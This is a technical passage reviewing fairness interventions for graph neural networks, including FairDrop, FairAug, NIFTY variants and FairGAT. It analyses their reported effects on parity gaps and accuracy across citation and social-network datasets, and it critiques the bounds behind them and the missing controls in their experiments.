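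In this example, about two thirds of FairDrop's advantage over the control comes from removing more edges. Similarly, the condition Jiang and colleagues derived for increased bias is harder to meet in a sparser graph.

Thinning also weakens the label signal, which grows with √d too, so keeping 27% of the edges roughly halves it. Testing whether the choice of edges matters would require comparing FairDrop with random dropout that removes the same number of edges. Spinelli and colleagues did not run this control, but Kose and Shen later did for edge deletion in their own method, FairAug.

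### Link prediction on citation networks

The original experiments tested FairDrop on link prediction, the task of guessing which pairs of nodes have a link, and on node embeddings, which are representations learned without labels. They did not include node classification. *FairProp* (2026) still lists FairDrop under link prediction.

For link prediction, Spinelli and colleagues used three networks of scientific papers, in which an edge is a citation and the features are the words of the abstract. The sensitive attribute is a paper's subject area, and these areas stand in for groups of people. Cora has 2,810 papers in seven areas, Citeseer has 2,110 in six, and PubMed has 19,717 in three. The GNN computes a representation for each paper and predicts a citation when two representations are similar enough.

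Fairness measures for this task have to compare pairs of nodes. The mixed dyadic parity gap is the difference between the model's link prediction rates for same-group and different-group pairs. The corresponding equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. A perfect predictor can have a large parity gap because papers cite their own field more than other fields.

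Spinelli and colleagues trained a GCN and a GAT (graph attention network), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They also ran FairAdj, a method for fair link prediction, in a shorter and a longer configuration. The results on Cora, averaged over ten runs and given in percentages or percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Mixed parity gap | Mixed equalized odds gap |
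| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 81.0 | 88.0 | 53.5 | 34.8 |
| GCN, unbiased dropout | 82.4 | 90.1 | 56.4 | 36.5 |
| GCN, FairDrop | 82.4 | 90.1 | 52.9 | 31.0 |
| GAT | 80.2 | 88.3 | 54.9 | 39.6 |
| GAT, unbiased dropout | 80.5 | 88.3 | 53.7 | 37.1 |
| GAT, FairDrop | 79.2 | 87.8 | 48.9 | 31.9 |
| FairAdj, shorter | 75.9 | 83.0 | 40.7 | 20.9 |
| FairAdj, longer | 71.8 | 79.0 | 32.3 | 15.8 |

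With GCN, FairDrop raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but unbiased dropout raised it by the same amount, so the gain did not come from the choice of edges. FairDrop's parity gap was 3.5 points lower than with unbiased dropout, but only 0.6 points lower than with the plain GCN, much less than the standard deviation between runs (about 2.4 points). With GAT, FairDrop reduced the parity gap by 6.0 points and lowered accuracy by one point.

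The results on the other two datasets were less consistent, although the paper's summary reports that FairDrop improved the fairness metrics on every dataset. On Citeseer, the mixed parity gap for GCN was 42.6 points both with and without FairDrop, and the gap for GAT rose from 42.4 to 42.9. On PubMed, the gap fell from 43.9 to 42.5 for GCN and from 42.3 to 37.4 for GAT. FairDrop had a lower gap than unbiased dropout in five of the six combinations of dataset and model.

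Removing half the edges at random did little to narrow the gap in these tests, and with GCN on Cora and Citeseer the gap grew by two to three points. FairDrop's effect on link prediction is therefore less likely to come from just having fewer edges, though random dropout at FairDrop's own rate could still have a different effect.

### The comparison with FairAdj

FairAdj, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns new edge weights. It alternates between training a link predictor and adjusting the adjacency matrix to bring the prediction rates for same-group and different-group pairs closer together. FairAdj targets the mixed parity gap directly, and on Cora it reduced the gap far more than FairDrop did, to 40.7 or 32.3 points. Accuracy was 5 or 9 points lower than with the plain GCN, and training took 16 or 41 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for a GCN with FairDrop.

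FairAdj looks better on Citeseer. Its shorter configuration had a mixed parity gap of 39.2 points, 3.4 below FairDrop's, and the same AUROC as the plain GCN (86.7). FairDrop's AUROC was higher, at 88.4, so the choice depends on how much accuracy one would give up for a smaller gap. Spinelli and colleagues ran FairDrop at a single value of δ, so their tables don't show how close it could get to FairAdj's gaps.

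The ranking also depends on how one groups the pairs. Spinelli and colleagues proposed another measure, the group dyadic gap, which counts each link once for the group at either end and compares the groups' prediction rates. By this measure, FairAdj increased the parity gap on Cora from 13.6 points for the plain GCN to 18.4 or 23.0, while FairDrop lowered it to 11.8.

A still finer measure gives each combination of two subject areas its own rate, for 28 rates on Cora. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 88.3 points for the plain GCN and 89.4 with FairDrop. For GAT, which had the clearest improvement on the mixed measure, the gap rose from 90.9 to 94.5. Some combinations probably contain only a handful of the roughly 1,600 test citations, so extreme rates are to be expected. Still, these results illustrate the objection by Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic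 Barrier*, that the mixed measure can hide disparities between subgroups. They also argue that parity is poorly suited to ranking tasks such as link recommendation. The reproducibility study *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) supports both criticisms.

Homophily seems to be the right target for reducing the mixed parity gap. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) generated 1,024 synthetic graphs for each of three settings, modelled on political blogs, friendships and scientific collaboration, and tried to predict each link predictor's parity gap from the graph's structure. For three standard link predictors, homophily alone had 81 to 97% of the explanatory power of their full set of structural measures. But when they tested six fairness methods, including FairAdj, other structural differences still affected parity after they controlled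 for homophily, such as whether the best-connected people belong mostly to one group. They did not test FairDrop, which does not take that difference into account.

### Node embeddings

In the embedding experiments, Spinelli and colleagues combined FairDrop with Node2Vec, which takes random walks through a graph and gives similar representations to nodes that occur on the same walks. FairDrop supplies a new copy of the graph for each batch of walks. To measure how much group information remained, they trained classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute from the embeddings.

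One dataset, DBLP, links 3,980 researchers who have written papers together, and the attribute is which of five continents they work on, so chance level is 20%. A small neural network predicting the continent from the embeddings scored 34.4% with FairDrop, 63.9% with DeBayes and 74.2% with FairWalk. DeBayes builds the group information into a prior so that the embedding need not contain it, and FairWalk changes the probabilities of the random walk. FairDrop also had the lowest accuracy in predicting links, at 88.1%, compared with 91.2% for DeBayes and 93.5% for FairWalk. With logistic regression as the classifier, DeBayes hid the continent better than FairDrop (20.0% against 31.6%). FairDrop took 50 seconds to train, FairWalk about 280 seconds and DeBayes 33 minutes.

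On a Facebook network of 4,039 users, the neural network predicted a user's gender from the FairDrop embedding correctly 49.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. When it was given the embeddings of both users at the ends of a link, it was right 99.0% of the time. Spinelli and colleagues attribute the higher scores for links to the additional information in the second embedding. Another possible reason is that users have about 44 links on average, so most of the test users may also have appeared in the training data. In either case, a chance-level score for single embeddings does not prove that the group information is gone.

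The embedding tables compare FairDrop with its competitors but include neither plain Node2Vec nor Node2Vec with unbiased dropout, so they don't show how much of the result is due to the biased choice of edges.

### What happens as δ grows

Spinelli and colleagues tested different values of δ. On the Facebook network, a higher δ left less gender information in the embeddings and, to their surprise, also improved link prediction. They suggest that too much similarity within groups and too little between them hurts link prediction, whereas in node classification, links within a class carry useful information. On Citeseer, values of δ between 0.2 and 0.3 reduced the parity gap with an equal or better AUROC. AUROC dropped substantially when δ was raised beyond a certain point.

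They attribute the drop to the loss of randomness in the copies, the small datasets and the two-layer aggregation. Losing edges would have much the same effect. In the 20-to-1 example, the share of surviving edges falls from 50% at δ = 0 to 23% at δ = 0.3 and 5% at δ = 0.5. Papers in Citeseer have only 3.5 neighbours on average. A paper with three neighbours, all from its own subject area, loses all three in 42% of the copies at δ = 0.25 and in 73% at δ = 0.4. Because changing δ alters both the number of edges and the proportion that are within groups, these experiments can't separate the two effects.

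### Biased dropout inside NIFTY

In *Biased Edge Dropout in NIFTY for Fair Graph Representation Learning*, Caldart, Pasa and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to node classification in a way that avoids this problem. They fix the drop rate (the share of edges to remove) and let NIFTY pick the edges at random. If the within-group share of the removed edges is below 0.5 + δ, they put some of the removed between-group edges back and remove the same number of within-group edges instead. The swap doesn't change the number of edges, so any difference from ordinary NIFTY should come from the mix of within-group and between-group edges.

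They tested three settings of δ at each of two drop rates on four datasets, with GCN as the backbone. The table compares ordinary NIFTY with their version at the higher drop rate and highest δ. The between-group shares follow from the homophily levels they report.

| Dataset | Drop rate | Between-group share | AUROC | ΔSP | ΔEO | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 10% | 19.1% → 20.1% | 68.71 → 67.17 | 2.87 → 0.85 | 2.74 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.50 |
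| Pokec-n | 20% | 4.4% → 5.5% | 66.52 → 66.39 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.74 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 25% | 46.4% → 58.5% | 84.28 → 83.97 | 2.09 → 2.30 | 1.11 → 0.44 | 1.61 → 1.24 |
| Credit Defaulter | 20% | 4.0% → 5.0% | 72.15 → 72.04 | 12.84 → 11.75 | 10.54 → 9.46 | 0.84 → 0.11 |

Caldart and colleagues conclude that their method significantly improves fairness on all four datasets if δ and the drop rate are chosen well. But the improvements don't correspond to the changes in the between-group share of links. In German Credit, ΔSP fell by two points although the share moved by only one. In Recidivism, the share moved by 12 points and ΔSP rose slightly. In Credit Defaulter, ΔSP fell by about as much at a drop rate of 1% as at 20%, although at 1% the swap raises the share only from 4.01% to 4.05%. A change that small can hardly have improved fairness by altering what the GNN aggregates,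 so part of the effect may come from something else in the training.

The training itself matters. Caldart and colleagues trained on German Credit for 2,500 epochs instead of NIFTY's usual 1,000, and their ordinary NIFTY had a ΔSP of 2 to 3 points, compared with 15.08 in the original paper. That difference is several times as large as any effect of the biased dropout.

Recidivism is a special case because its links are almost evenly mixed from the start. A defendant has about 34 neighbours, 46.4% of them from the other group, so the factor (1 − 2q)√d is only 0.4 and averaging already blurs the groups. Dropping 10% of the edges with FairDrop's bias brings the between-group share to 49% or 50%, and ΔSP fell from 2.26 to 1.40 or 1.67. Dropping 25% brings the share to 54% or 59%. At 59%, the factor is about −0.9, so the groups are further apart than in the original graph, in reverse order. ΔSP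 rose by 0.2 points at both 25% settings. This pattern in ΔSP is what one would expect from the formula, but ΔEO rose at the lower drop rate and fell at the higher one.

In *FairGNN-Bagging*, Valdivia, Barros and colleagues also ran NIFTY with and without biased dropout on three datasets. With biased dropout, ΔSP fell from 3.11 to 2.64 on German Credit and from 1.96 to 1.79 on Credit Defaulter, but rose from 3.49 to 3.77 on Recidivism. All three changes were well within the variation between runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of biasing the dropout, because the biased version dropped 30% of the edges and ordinary NIFTY dropped 0.1%. They then trained groups of 10 or 20 NIFTY models on different copies of the graph and combined the models' predictions by voting. Random and biased dropout both removed 30% of the edges from each copy, though the settings inside NIFTY still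 differed. With majority voting, random dropout gave a lower ΔSP than biased dropout in five of six comparisons.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers reported much larger improvements. In *Fair graph representation learning*, Franco, D'Amato and colleagues (2024) capped the share of within-group edges in each copy and trained a separate network to remove group differences from the features. When the task was to label the remaining nodes of a known graph, ΔSP fell from 57 to 5 points on Credit Defaulter with no loss of accuracy, and from 31 to 3 points on Recidivism with a 4-point loss of accuracy. The researchers did not test the two changes separately, but they attribute most of the improvement to the new features.

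### Weighing hubs and triangles

FairDrop treats all within-group edges alike, and Spinelli and colleagues suggested choosing among them more selectively in future work. In *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, Lu, Tian and colleagues do this by flagging a within-group edge if it touches a hub (a node with many neighbours) or belongs to a triangle (its two nodes share a neighbour).

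In each aggregation step, a flagged edge gets a weight of zero with probability p, which is between 0.1 and 0.3. Otherwise it gets a reduced weight γ, which is between 0.7 and 0.9. All other edges keep a weight of 1. On average, a flagged edge therefore keeps between 49% and 81% of its influence. If all within-group edges in the 20-to-1 example were flagged, the between-group share of the total weight would rise from 4.8% to between 6% and 9%, compared with 13% under FairDrop.

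Lu and colleagues count a node as a hub if its number of neighbours exceeds a threshold set between the 40th and the 60th percentile, so a node with a typical number of links can qualify. Since well-connected nodes account for most of the edges, the rule probably flags the large majority of within-group edges.

The method also adds a term to the loss that penalizes the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, a smooth version of ΔSP. Its weight grows over the first 100 epochs. The full method had a lower ΔSP than a plain GCN on all five datasets in the experiments and was 5 to 11 points more accurate. The accuracy gain does not come from the filtering, because a version without it was almost as accurate (within 1.3 points on every dataset). The ablation shows where the reduction in ΔSP comes from:

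| Dataset | Plain GCN | Full method | No filtering | Random filtering | No fairness loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBA | 9.50 | 2.29 | 9.20 | 7.43 | 6.54 |
| German Credit | 6.45 | 3.12 | 1.74 | 2.12 | 4.47 |
| Credit Defaulter | 3.45 | 1.48 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 8.91 |
| Income | 14.68 | 3.38 | 2.88 | 3.25 | 21.84 |
| Pokec-n | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.06 | 0.57 |

Income is a graph of 14,821 people from US census data, with race as the sensitive attribute and an income above $50,000 as the label. The fairness loss accounts for nearly all of the reduction in ΔSP on this dataset and on Credit Defaulter. Without it, ΔSP is 21.84 on Income and 8.91 on Credit Defaulter, but with it ΔSP is low whether or not the method filters edges. On three of the five datasets, the version without filtering had a lower ΔSP than the full method.

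The random filtering column shows results when the same number of edges is filtered but the edges are picked at random, a control that FairDrop's original tests lacked. ΔSP was lower with random edges than with flagged ones on German Credit, Credit Defaulter, Income and Pokec-n, although the difference was small on all but German Credit. Lu and colleagues still attribute the method's gains to targeted filtering rather than to the number of edges modified. Only the NBA result clearly supports this, with a ΔSP of 2.29 for flagged edges and 7.43 for random ones. That test set contains about 100 players, and the full method's ΔSP had a standard deviation of 2.16 points between runs.

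Taking hubs and triangles into account made no consistent difference either. When Lu and colleagues flagged every within-group edge, as FairDrop does, ΔSP was lower than with the full rule on German Credit (1.60), Credit Defaulter (0.61) and Income (2.60), about the same on Pokec-n (1.19) and higher on NBA (4.44).

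## FairAug: setting masking and deletion rates from a bound on correlation

FairDrop removes edges at rates the user chooses, whatever the graph looks like. Kose and Shen wanted to use the graph to decide what to change and by how much. They proved an upper bound on the correlation between averaged features and s, then looked for ways to reduce each part of the bound. The resulting method, FairAug, masks features, samples nodes, deletes edges and adds edges.

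### The bound

Let ρ_i be the correlation, over all N nodes, between s and the i-th feature after one round of averaging. Theorem 1 limits the sum of these correlations, ignoring their signs:

Σ|ρ_i| ≤ C · [G · max(γ₁, γ₂) + 2NΔ].

The terms are:

- G is the sum over all features of |g|, the difference between the groups' means before averaging.
- γ₁ = |1 − r₀ − r₁|, where r₀ and r₁ are the shares of nodes in each group that have at least one between-group edge.
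- γ₂ = |1 − 2·min(q₀, q₁)|, where q₀ and q₁ are the average shares of other-group neighbours for the nodes in each group.
- Δ is the largest distance between any node's value on any feature and the mean of that node's group.
- C is the sum over all features of √(p₀p₁)/σ_i, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the nodes and σ_i is the standard deviation of feature i after averaging.

A few unusual nodes hardly affect γ₂, which depends on group averages, but a single extreme node can determine Δ, which is a maximum.

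The proof starts from the fact that a correlation with a two-valued attribute is a rescaled difference in means. Specifically, ρ_i is the gap between the groups' means after averaging, multiplied by √(p₀p₁)/σ_i. To find that gap, the proof replaces each neighbour's value with the mean of the neighbour's group, which introduces an error of at most Δ. The gap is then

(1 − q₀ − q₁)g ± 2Δ.

The first part is the shrunken gap from the earlier single-feature calculation. The second part allows for neighbours who are not typical of their group. It is needed because Dong and colleagues' synthetic graph had a gap after aggregation even though g was zero.

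The proof next bounds 1 − q₀ − q₁. A node's other-group share is zero if it has no between-group edges and at most one otherwise, so q₀ can't exceed r₀ and q₁ can't exceed r₁. The expression is therefore at least 1 − r₀ − r₁. It is also at most 1 − 2·min(q₀, q₁), so its absolute value is at most the larger of γ₁ and γ₂. Summing over the features gives the theorem.

### How much the bound guarantees

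Lowering an upper bound is only sure to lower the correlation if the bound is close to it, and this bound is far above it. Suppose there are two groups of 500 nodes and one feature, whose group means differ by half a standard deviation (σ). Each node has 16 neighbours, one of them from the other group. After averaging, the feature's correlation with s is about 0.66. If the most extreme node is 3σ from its group's mean, the bound is about 9,000, although no correlation can exceed 1.

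Most of this excess comes from the factor N in the last term. The proof adds an error of 2Δ for each feature but multiplies by the number of nodes instead of the number of features. Using the number of features, here one, would give a bound of about 10, which still rules nothing out. With many features, the bound is even looser, because the proof multiplies the sum of the scaling factors by the sum of the gaps instead of multiplying each factor by its own gap and adding the results. For 100 similar features, that alone makes the bound 100 times too large.

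The term γ₁ can even rise when it should fall. It equals 1 when no node has a between-group edge, but also when every node has one. In an appendix, Kose and Shen added edges to a sample of Pokec-z until each user had equally many neighbours from both regions. This brought 1 − q₀ − q₁ to zero, its ideal value, and γ₂ fell from 0.90 to zero. But γ₁ rose from 0.66 to 1.00, so max(γ₁, γ₂) rose from 0.90 to 1.00. The bound would have been tighter and avoided this problem if the proof had kept |1 − q₀ − q₁| instead of replacing it with the two γ terms.

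C also changes with the edges. Adding between-group edges narrows the gap, but it also makes σ_i smaller and C larger through the √d effect.

Finally, a feature can reveal a person's group even if its correlation with s is zero. For example, if a feature is 0 for everyone in one group, 1 for half of the other group and −1 for the rest, it is uncorrelated with s, but its value shows which group each person is in. A GNN can use such a pattern because its layers are nonlinear.

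Kose and Shen use the theorem as a guideline for choosing what to change in the graph. It can't prove that a changed graph is fairer, so only experiments can show whether the changes help.

### Masking features

FairAug masks features with a large difference between the groups more often than others. It first rescales the differences so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

ḡ_i = (|g_i| − min|g|) / (max|g| − min|g|).

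The probability of masking feature i is then

min(α · ḡ_i / mean(ḡ), 1),

where α sets the average masking rate, as long as no probability reaches 1. FairAug masks a feature for all nodes in a view at once.

For four features whose means differ by 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and α = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Difference in means | Rescaled | Masking rate | Expected difference left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
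| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.08 | 0.092 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.228 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.312 |

The differences sum to 1.0 before masking and to an expected 0.632 after it. Masking every feature with a probability of 20% would leave an expected 0.8. Kose and Shen prove that their rates never do worse on this measure than a uniform rate with the same average, because the features with the largest differences are masked more often.

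Because of the rescaling, FairAug never masks the feature with the smallest difference, even if that difference is large. With differences of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, it would mask only the last feature. The formula also uses the raw difference in means instead of the standardized gap, so a feature with a larger numerical range gets masked more often unless all features share a common scale. It ignores the label too, so a feature essential for the prediction can have the highest masking rate.

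### Sampling nodes

To reduce γ₁, FairAug trains on only part of the graph in each epoch. In each group, it keeps every node that has a between-group edge and randomly samples an equal number of nodes that don't. Half the selected nodes in each group then have a between-group edge, which makes γ₁ zero.

The Pokec-z sample in the experiments has 7,659 users, of whom 1,204 have a link to someone in the other region. Sampling by this rule would leave 2,408 users. To avoid very small graphs, Kose and Shen draw at least 25% of the users without such a link. About 37% of all users then take part in each epoch, and γ₁ falls to 0.11 instead of zero.

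The larger effect is on the mix of edges. All between-group edges survive, because FairAug keeps the nodes at both ends. An edge between two users who have no between-group edges survives only if FairAug draws both of them, a chance of about 1 in 16 at a sampling rate of 25%. Node sampling therefore also deletes a large share of within-group edges. On Pokec-z, it lowers γ₂ from 0.90 to 0.59.

### Deleting and adding edges

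γ₂ is zero when each node has as many neighbours from one group as from the other. Because balancing every node separately would take too long on large graphs, FairAug balances only the totals. Let E_b be the number of between-group edges and E₀ and E₁ the numbers of edges within each group. FairAug keeps a between-group edge with probability π and an edge within group 0 with probability

π · E_b / (2E₀),

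and likewise for group 1. On average, this leaves πE_b edges between the groups and half that number within each group. Kose and Shen set π to 1 on the Pokec graphs, so all between-group edges remain.

This rule would delete most of the edges in a graph like Pokec-z, where few edges connect the two groups. The Pokec-z sample has 1,730 edges between the two regions, 23,428 within the larger region and 15,942 within the smaller. The rule would keep 3.7% of the edges within the larger region and 5.4% within the smaller, leaving about 3,460 edges in total for 7,659 users.

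Kose and Shen therefore capped the deletion probability at 50%. On Pokec, both groups reach the cap, so the method deletes half of all within-group edges. They had criticized FairDrop for using rates that don't depend on the graph, but the cap gives their own method fixed rates on Pokec too. The ratio of within-group to between-group edges falls from about 23 to 11, and γ₂ falls from 0.90 to 0.87. FairDrop at δ = 0.25 would divide the ratio by three instead of two.

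For sparse graphs, FairAug can add edges instead. It links random pairs of nodes, one from each group, until there are as many between-group as within-group edges. But it draws only from nodes that already have a between-group edge. On the original Pokec-z sample, the 37,640 new edges would all be among the same 1,204 users, who would gain around 60 neighbours each, while the other 84% of users would gain none. This explains why γ₂ falls only to 0.77 although the edge totals are balanced.

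The full method applies node sampling, edge deletion and edge addition in that order, together with feature masking. On Pokec-z, γ₂ falls from 0.90 to 0.59 after sampling, then to 0.50 after deletion and 0.43 after addition.

### GRACE and contrastive learning

Kose and Shen tested FairAug mainly with contrastive learning, which trains a GNN without labels. GRACE, a method that Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes two randomly altered views of the graph. It trains the GNN to give each node similar representations in both views and to make them different from those of all other nodes. For node i, the loss is

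−log [ e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + Σ e^(b_k/τ)) ],

where a is the similarity between the node's own two representations and the b_k are its similarities to every other node in both views. The loss falls when a rises or any b_k falls. A smaller τ puts more weight on the nodes that are most similar to node i; here τ was 0.4.

GRACE's loss also penalizes similarity between different nodes, which NIFTY's similarity loss does not. A user's region helps distinguish that user from people elsewhere, so the GNN can lower this loss by keeping any information about region that both views contain. FairAug replaces GRACE's random alterations with its own, so that less of this information is available.

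The GNN was a two-layer GCN that produced 256-dimensional representations. A logistic regression then predicted the users' field of work from these representations. Kose and Shen trained it on 90% of the nodes, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for three random splits.

### Results on Pokec

The table shows averages and standard deviations, in percentages or percentage points. GCA is a version of GRACE whose alterations depend on how central the nodes are in the graph, and Infomax is another contrastive method. Neither takes groups into account. The version of NIFTY in the table trains without labels.

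| Method | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE | 67.09 | 6.20 ± 2.22 | 67.90 | 8.85 ± 1.39 |
| GCA | 66.85 | 7.40 ± 4.14 | 67.02 | 5.31 ± 0.62 |
| Infomax | 65.56 | 4.82 ± 1.89 | 65.71 | 5.18 ± 2.15 |
| NIFTY | 66.09 | 5.86 ± 1.97 | 65.44 | 5.18 ± 2.80 |
| FairAug | 67.04 | 3.29 ± 1.66 | 67.88 | 4.81 ± 0.59 |
| without masking | 66.88 | 4.64 ± 1.91 | 66.15 | 7.61 ± 0.29 |
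| without node sampling | 67.01 | 6.05 ± 2.63 | 66.33 | 6.26 ± 0.26 |
| without edge deletion | 67.38 | 2.66 ± 3.22 | 67.57 | 3.37 ± 0.62 |
| without edge addition | 66.96 | 2.86 ± 1.79 | 67.96 | 7.13 ± 0.29 |

FairAug roughly halved ΔSP on both graphs compared with GRACE, with almost no change in accuracy. ΔEO also fell, from 6.18 to 3.04 on Pokec-z and from 10.13 to 6.52 on Pokec-n. The ΔSP result is more reliable on Pokec-n, where the 4.0-point improvement is about three times the larger of the two standard deviations. On Pokec-z, the 2.9-point improvement is not much larger than the variation between splits, and there were only three splits.

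However, GRACE is a weak baseline for fairness on Pokec-n. GCA, Infomax and NIFTY all had a ΔSP within half a point of FairAug's. FairAug's main advantage over them there was accuracy, which was 0.9 to 2.4 points higher.

In the ablation, node sampling was the most important step on Pokec-z. Without it, ΔSP was 6.05, almost as high as with GRACE. On Pokec-n, masking and edge addition mattered more. But sampling also makes the training graph much smaller, and the ablation has no control that samples the same number of users at random. It therefore doesn't show whether the choice of users or the smaller graph reduced ΔSP.

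Edge deletion raised ΔSP on both graphs, even though deletion after sampling reduces γ₂. Kose and Shen's explanation is that sampling has already removed many within-group edges, so deleting more of them distorts the graph and makes the results unstable. The ablation also shows that the bound is a limited guide to ΔSP. Edge addition also lowers γ₂ on both graphs, but it raised ΔSP slightly on Pokec-z and lowered it by 2.3 points on Pokec-n.

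Masking contributed a surprising amount given how little of it there was. Kose and Shen masked no features in one view (α = 0) and about a tenth of them in the other (α = 0.1). Higher rates didn't have a consistent effect. With α at 0.2 and 0.3, ΔSP was 4.42 on Pokec-z and 4.95 on Pokec-n, both higher than in the main experiment, but with α at 0.3 and 0.4 it was 2.99 and 3.38, both lower.

### Why node sampling failed on Facebook graphs

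Two other graphs, UCSD34 and Berkeley13, contain Facebook friendships at two American universities, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The task was link prediction, and ΔSP was the difference between the predicted link rates for same-gender and different-gender pairs. FairAug did not clearly improve on GRACE. On UCSD34, ΔSP was 0.49 points for GRACE, 0.71 for FairAug and 0.41 for FairAug without node sampling. On Berkeley13, the corresponding values were 0.76, 0.70 and 0.68. The standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so these differences are weak evidence that any of the methods is fairer than another.

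These graphs also had little structural bias to correct. Judging by the edge totals, 1 − q₀ − q₁ is about 0.02 on UCSD34 and 0.08 on Berkeley13, so averaging already removes nearly all of the difference between the groups' means. Yet γ₁ is about 0.9 on both, because around 95% of the users have at least one friend of the other gender. To reduce γ₁, FairAug has to remove users who have between-group edges, which also removes those edges.

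The floor for this case is 50%, so FairAug randomly samples half of these users and keeps everyone without a between-group edge. On UCSD34, γ₁ fell only from 0.91 to 0.86, while γ₂ rose from 0.18 to 0.45. Because γ₁ was still larger, the γ part of the bound improved even though the mix of neighbours got worse. Kose and Shen acknowledge that removing nodes with between-group edges is counterintuitive, and that γ₁ appears in the upper bound but not in the exact expression for the correlation. They conclude that node sampling suits graphs where most nodes have no between-group edges.

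They illustrated the contrast with two eight-node graphs, one resembling Pokec and the other the Facebook networks. The table gives the exact difference between the groups after averaging, summed over five features, for one possible outcome of each operation.

| Operation | Pokec-like graph | Facebook-like graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.865 | 0.558 |
| Node sampling | 0.771 | 0.892 |
| Edge deletion | 0.792 | 0.497 |
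| Edge addition | 0.111 | 0.293 |

Sampling reduces the difference in means after one round of averaging in the first graph but increases it in the second. Edge addition reduces this difference the most in both graphs, but its mixed results on the real Pokec graphs show that a smaller difference does not always lead to a lower ΔSP.

### Deleting the same number of edges

FairDrop's original tests could not separate the effect of removing more edges from that of choosing which edges to remove. Kose and Shen dealt with this problem in a separate experiment on link prediction. They trained a two-layer GCN on versions of the three citation networks from FairDrop's tests and compared their edge deletion with random edge dropout that removed the same number of edges. The results are averages over six splits, with random dropout first:

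| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 82.79 → 80.38 | 90.52 → 87.95 | 57.22 → 48.78 | 36.18 → 27.79 |
| Citeseer | 78.30 → 77.26 | 87.93 → 86.79 | 43.05 → 39.90 | 25.45 → 25.02 |
| PubMed | 88.63 → 87.48 | 95.14 → 94.15 | 45.59 → 40.90 | 15.81 → 11.70 |

ΔSP fell by 3 to 8 points, and the number of edges can't explain the drop. The drop is several times the standard deviation between splits on Cora (about 2.5 points) and PubMed (about 1 point), and about equal to it on Citeseer. This is better evidence for choosing edges by group than FairDrop's own tests, but it applies to link prediction. In that task, the within-group edges the method deletes are also examples of the links the model tends to overpredict.

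Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.4 points. Papers mostly cite others in their own subject area, so the deleted edges would have helped predict citations. The experiment also did not include a GCN trained on the full graph. In Spinelli and colleagues' tests on Cora, random dropout increased the gap by about three points, so the benefit over using the full graph may be smaller than 8 points.

### Later work on the analysis

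A journal version, *Demystifying and Mitigating Bias for Node Representation Learning* (Kose and Shen, 2024), also derives augmentations from an analysis of the features and the graph structure. Other researchers have applied the idea to federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without pooling their data. Under its own assumptions about the data and the model, *Equipping Federated Graph Neural Networks with Structure-aware Group Fairness* (2023) gives a formula, instead of an upper bound, for the correlation between representations and s, and uses it to study how the balance of within-group and between-group links affects that correlation.

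Kose and Shen (2023), in *FairGAT*, changed the analysis more substantially. They replaced the correlation with the difference between the groups' mean predictions and followed it through each layer of a GAT, which learns a weight for each neighbour. Let w be the total weight that a node gives to neighbours from the other group, which they assume is the same for all nodes that have such neighbours. The bound for a layer contains the factor

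|1 − w·r₀ − w·r₁|.

The product w·r₀ is the average weight on other-group neighbours for nodes in group 0, so it has the same role as q₀. The new bound contains a weighted version of |1 − q₀ − q₁|, the expression that the FairAug proof replaced with γ₁ and γ₂.

FairGAT leaves the edges in place and sets w to the value that makes this factor smallest, up to a limit the practitioner sets. On the Pokec-z sample from the FairAug experiments, r₀ + r₁ is only 0.34. Even if w were 1, so that users with any between-group neighbours gave no weight to anyone in their own region, the factor would still be 0.66. Changing the weights of existing edges can't help the 84% of users who have no between-group edges.

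FairGAT also normalizes the weight matrices and scales down the representations, because both appear in the bound. Compared with a plain GAT, it reduced ΔSP from 3.63 points to 2.55 on Pokec-z, from 2.26 to 0.71 on Pokec-n and from 8.08 to 7.39 on Recidivism, with accuracy within a point. These reductions are all smaller than the plain GAT's standard deviations. ΔEO fell more clearly on Pokec, from 4.30 to 1.63 on Pokec-z and from 3.56 to 1.23 on Pokec-n. The reduction in ΔSP on Pokec-z depended on the new weights for neighbours. With only the other two changes, ΔSP was 5.59, higher than the plain GAT's.

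Kose and Shen describe ΔSP as a special case of the difference in mean predictions. This is true only if the model assigns labels at random according to its predicted probabilities. Suppose a model uses the usual cut-off of 50% and gives everyone in one group a probability of 51% and everyone in the other 49%. The difference in mean predictions is then 2 percentage points, but ΔSP is 100.

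## EDITS and FairVGNN: learning which features and edges to change

FairAug uses formulas to decide which features to mask and how many edges to delete, whereas EDITS and FairVGNN learn from the data what to change. EDITS changes both features and edges once, before GNN training begins. FairVGNN masks features during training and does not change the edges.

### Two synthetic graphs

Dong and colleagues based EDITS on what aggregation did to two synthetic graphs, each with 500 men and 500 women. Each person has two features. In the first graph, both features have a mean of 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women, with a standard deviation of 1. Any two people have a 0.2% chance of a link, whatever their gender, so people have two neighbours on average.

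A GCN averages each person's own features with those of their neighbours. For someone with two neighbours and equal weights, this shrinks the gap between the groups from 3 to 1, because random neighbours move everyone's average towards the middle. The scatter within each group only falls from 1 to about 0.9, so the groups overlap much more than before. They stay partly separate because a person's own features still make up a third of the average.

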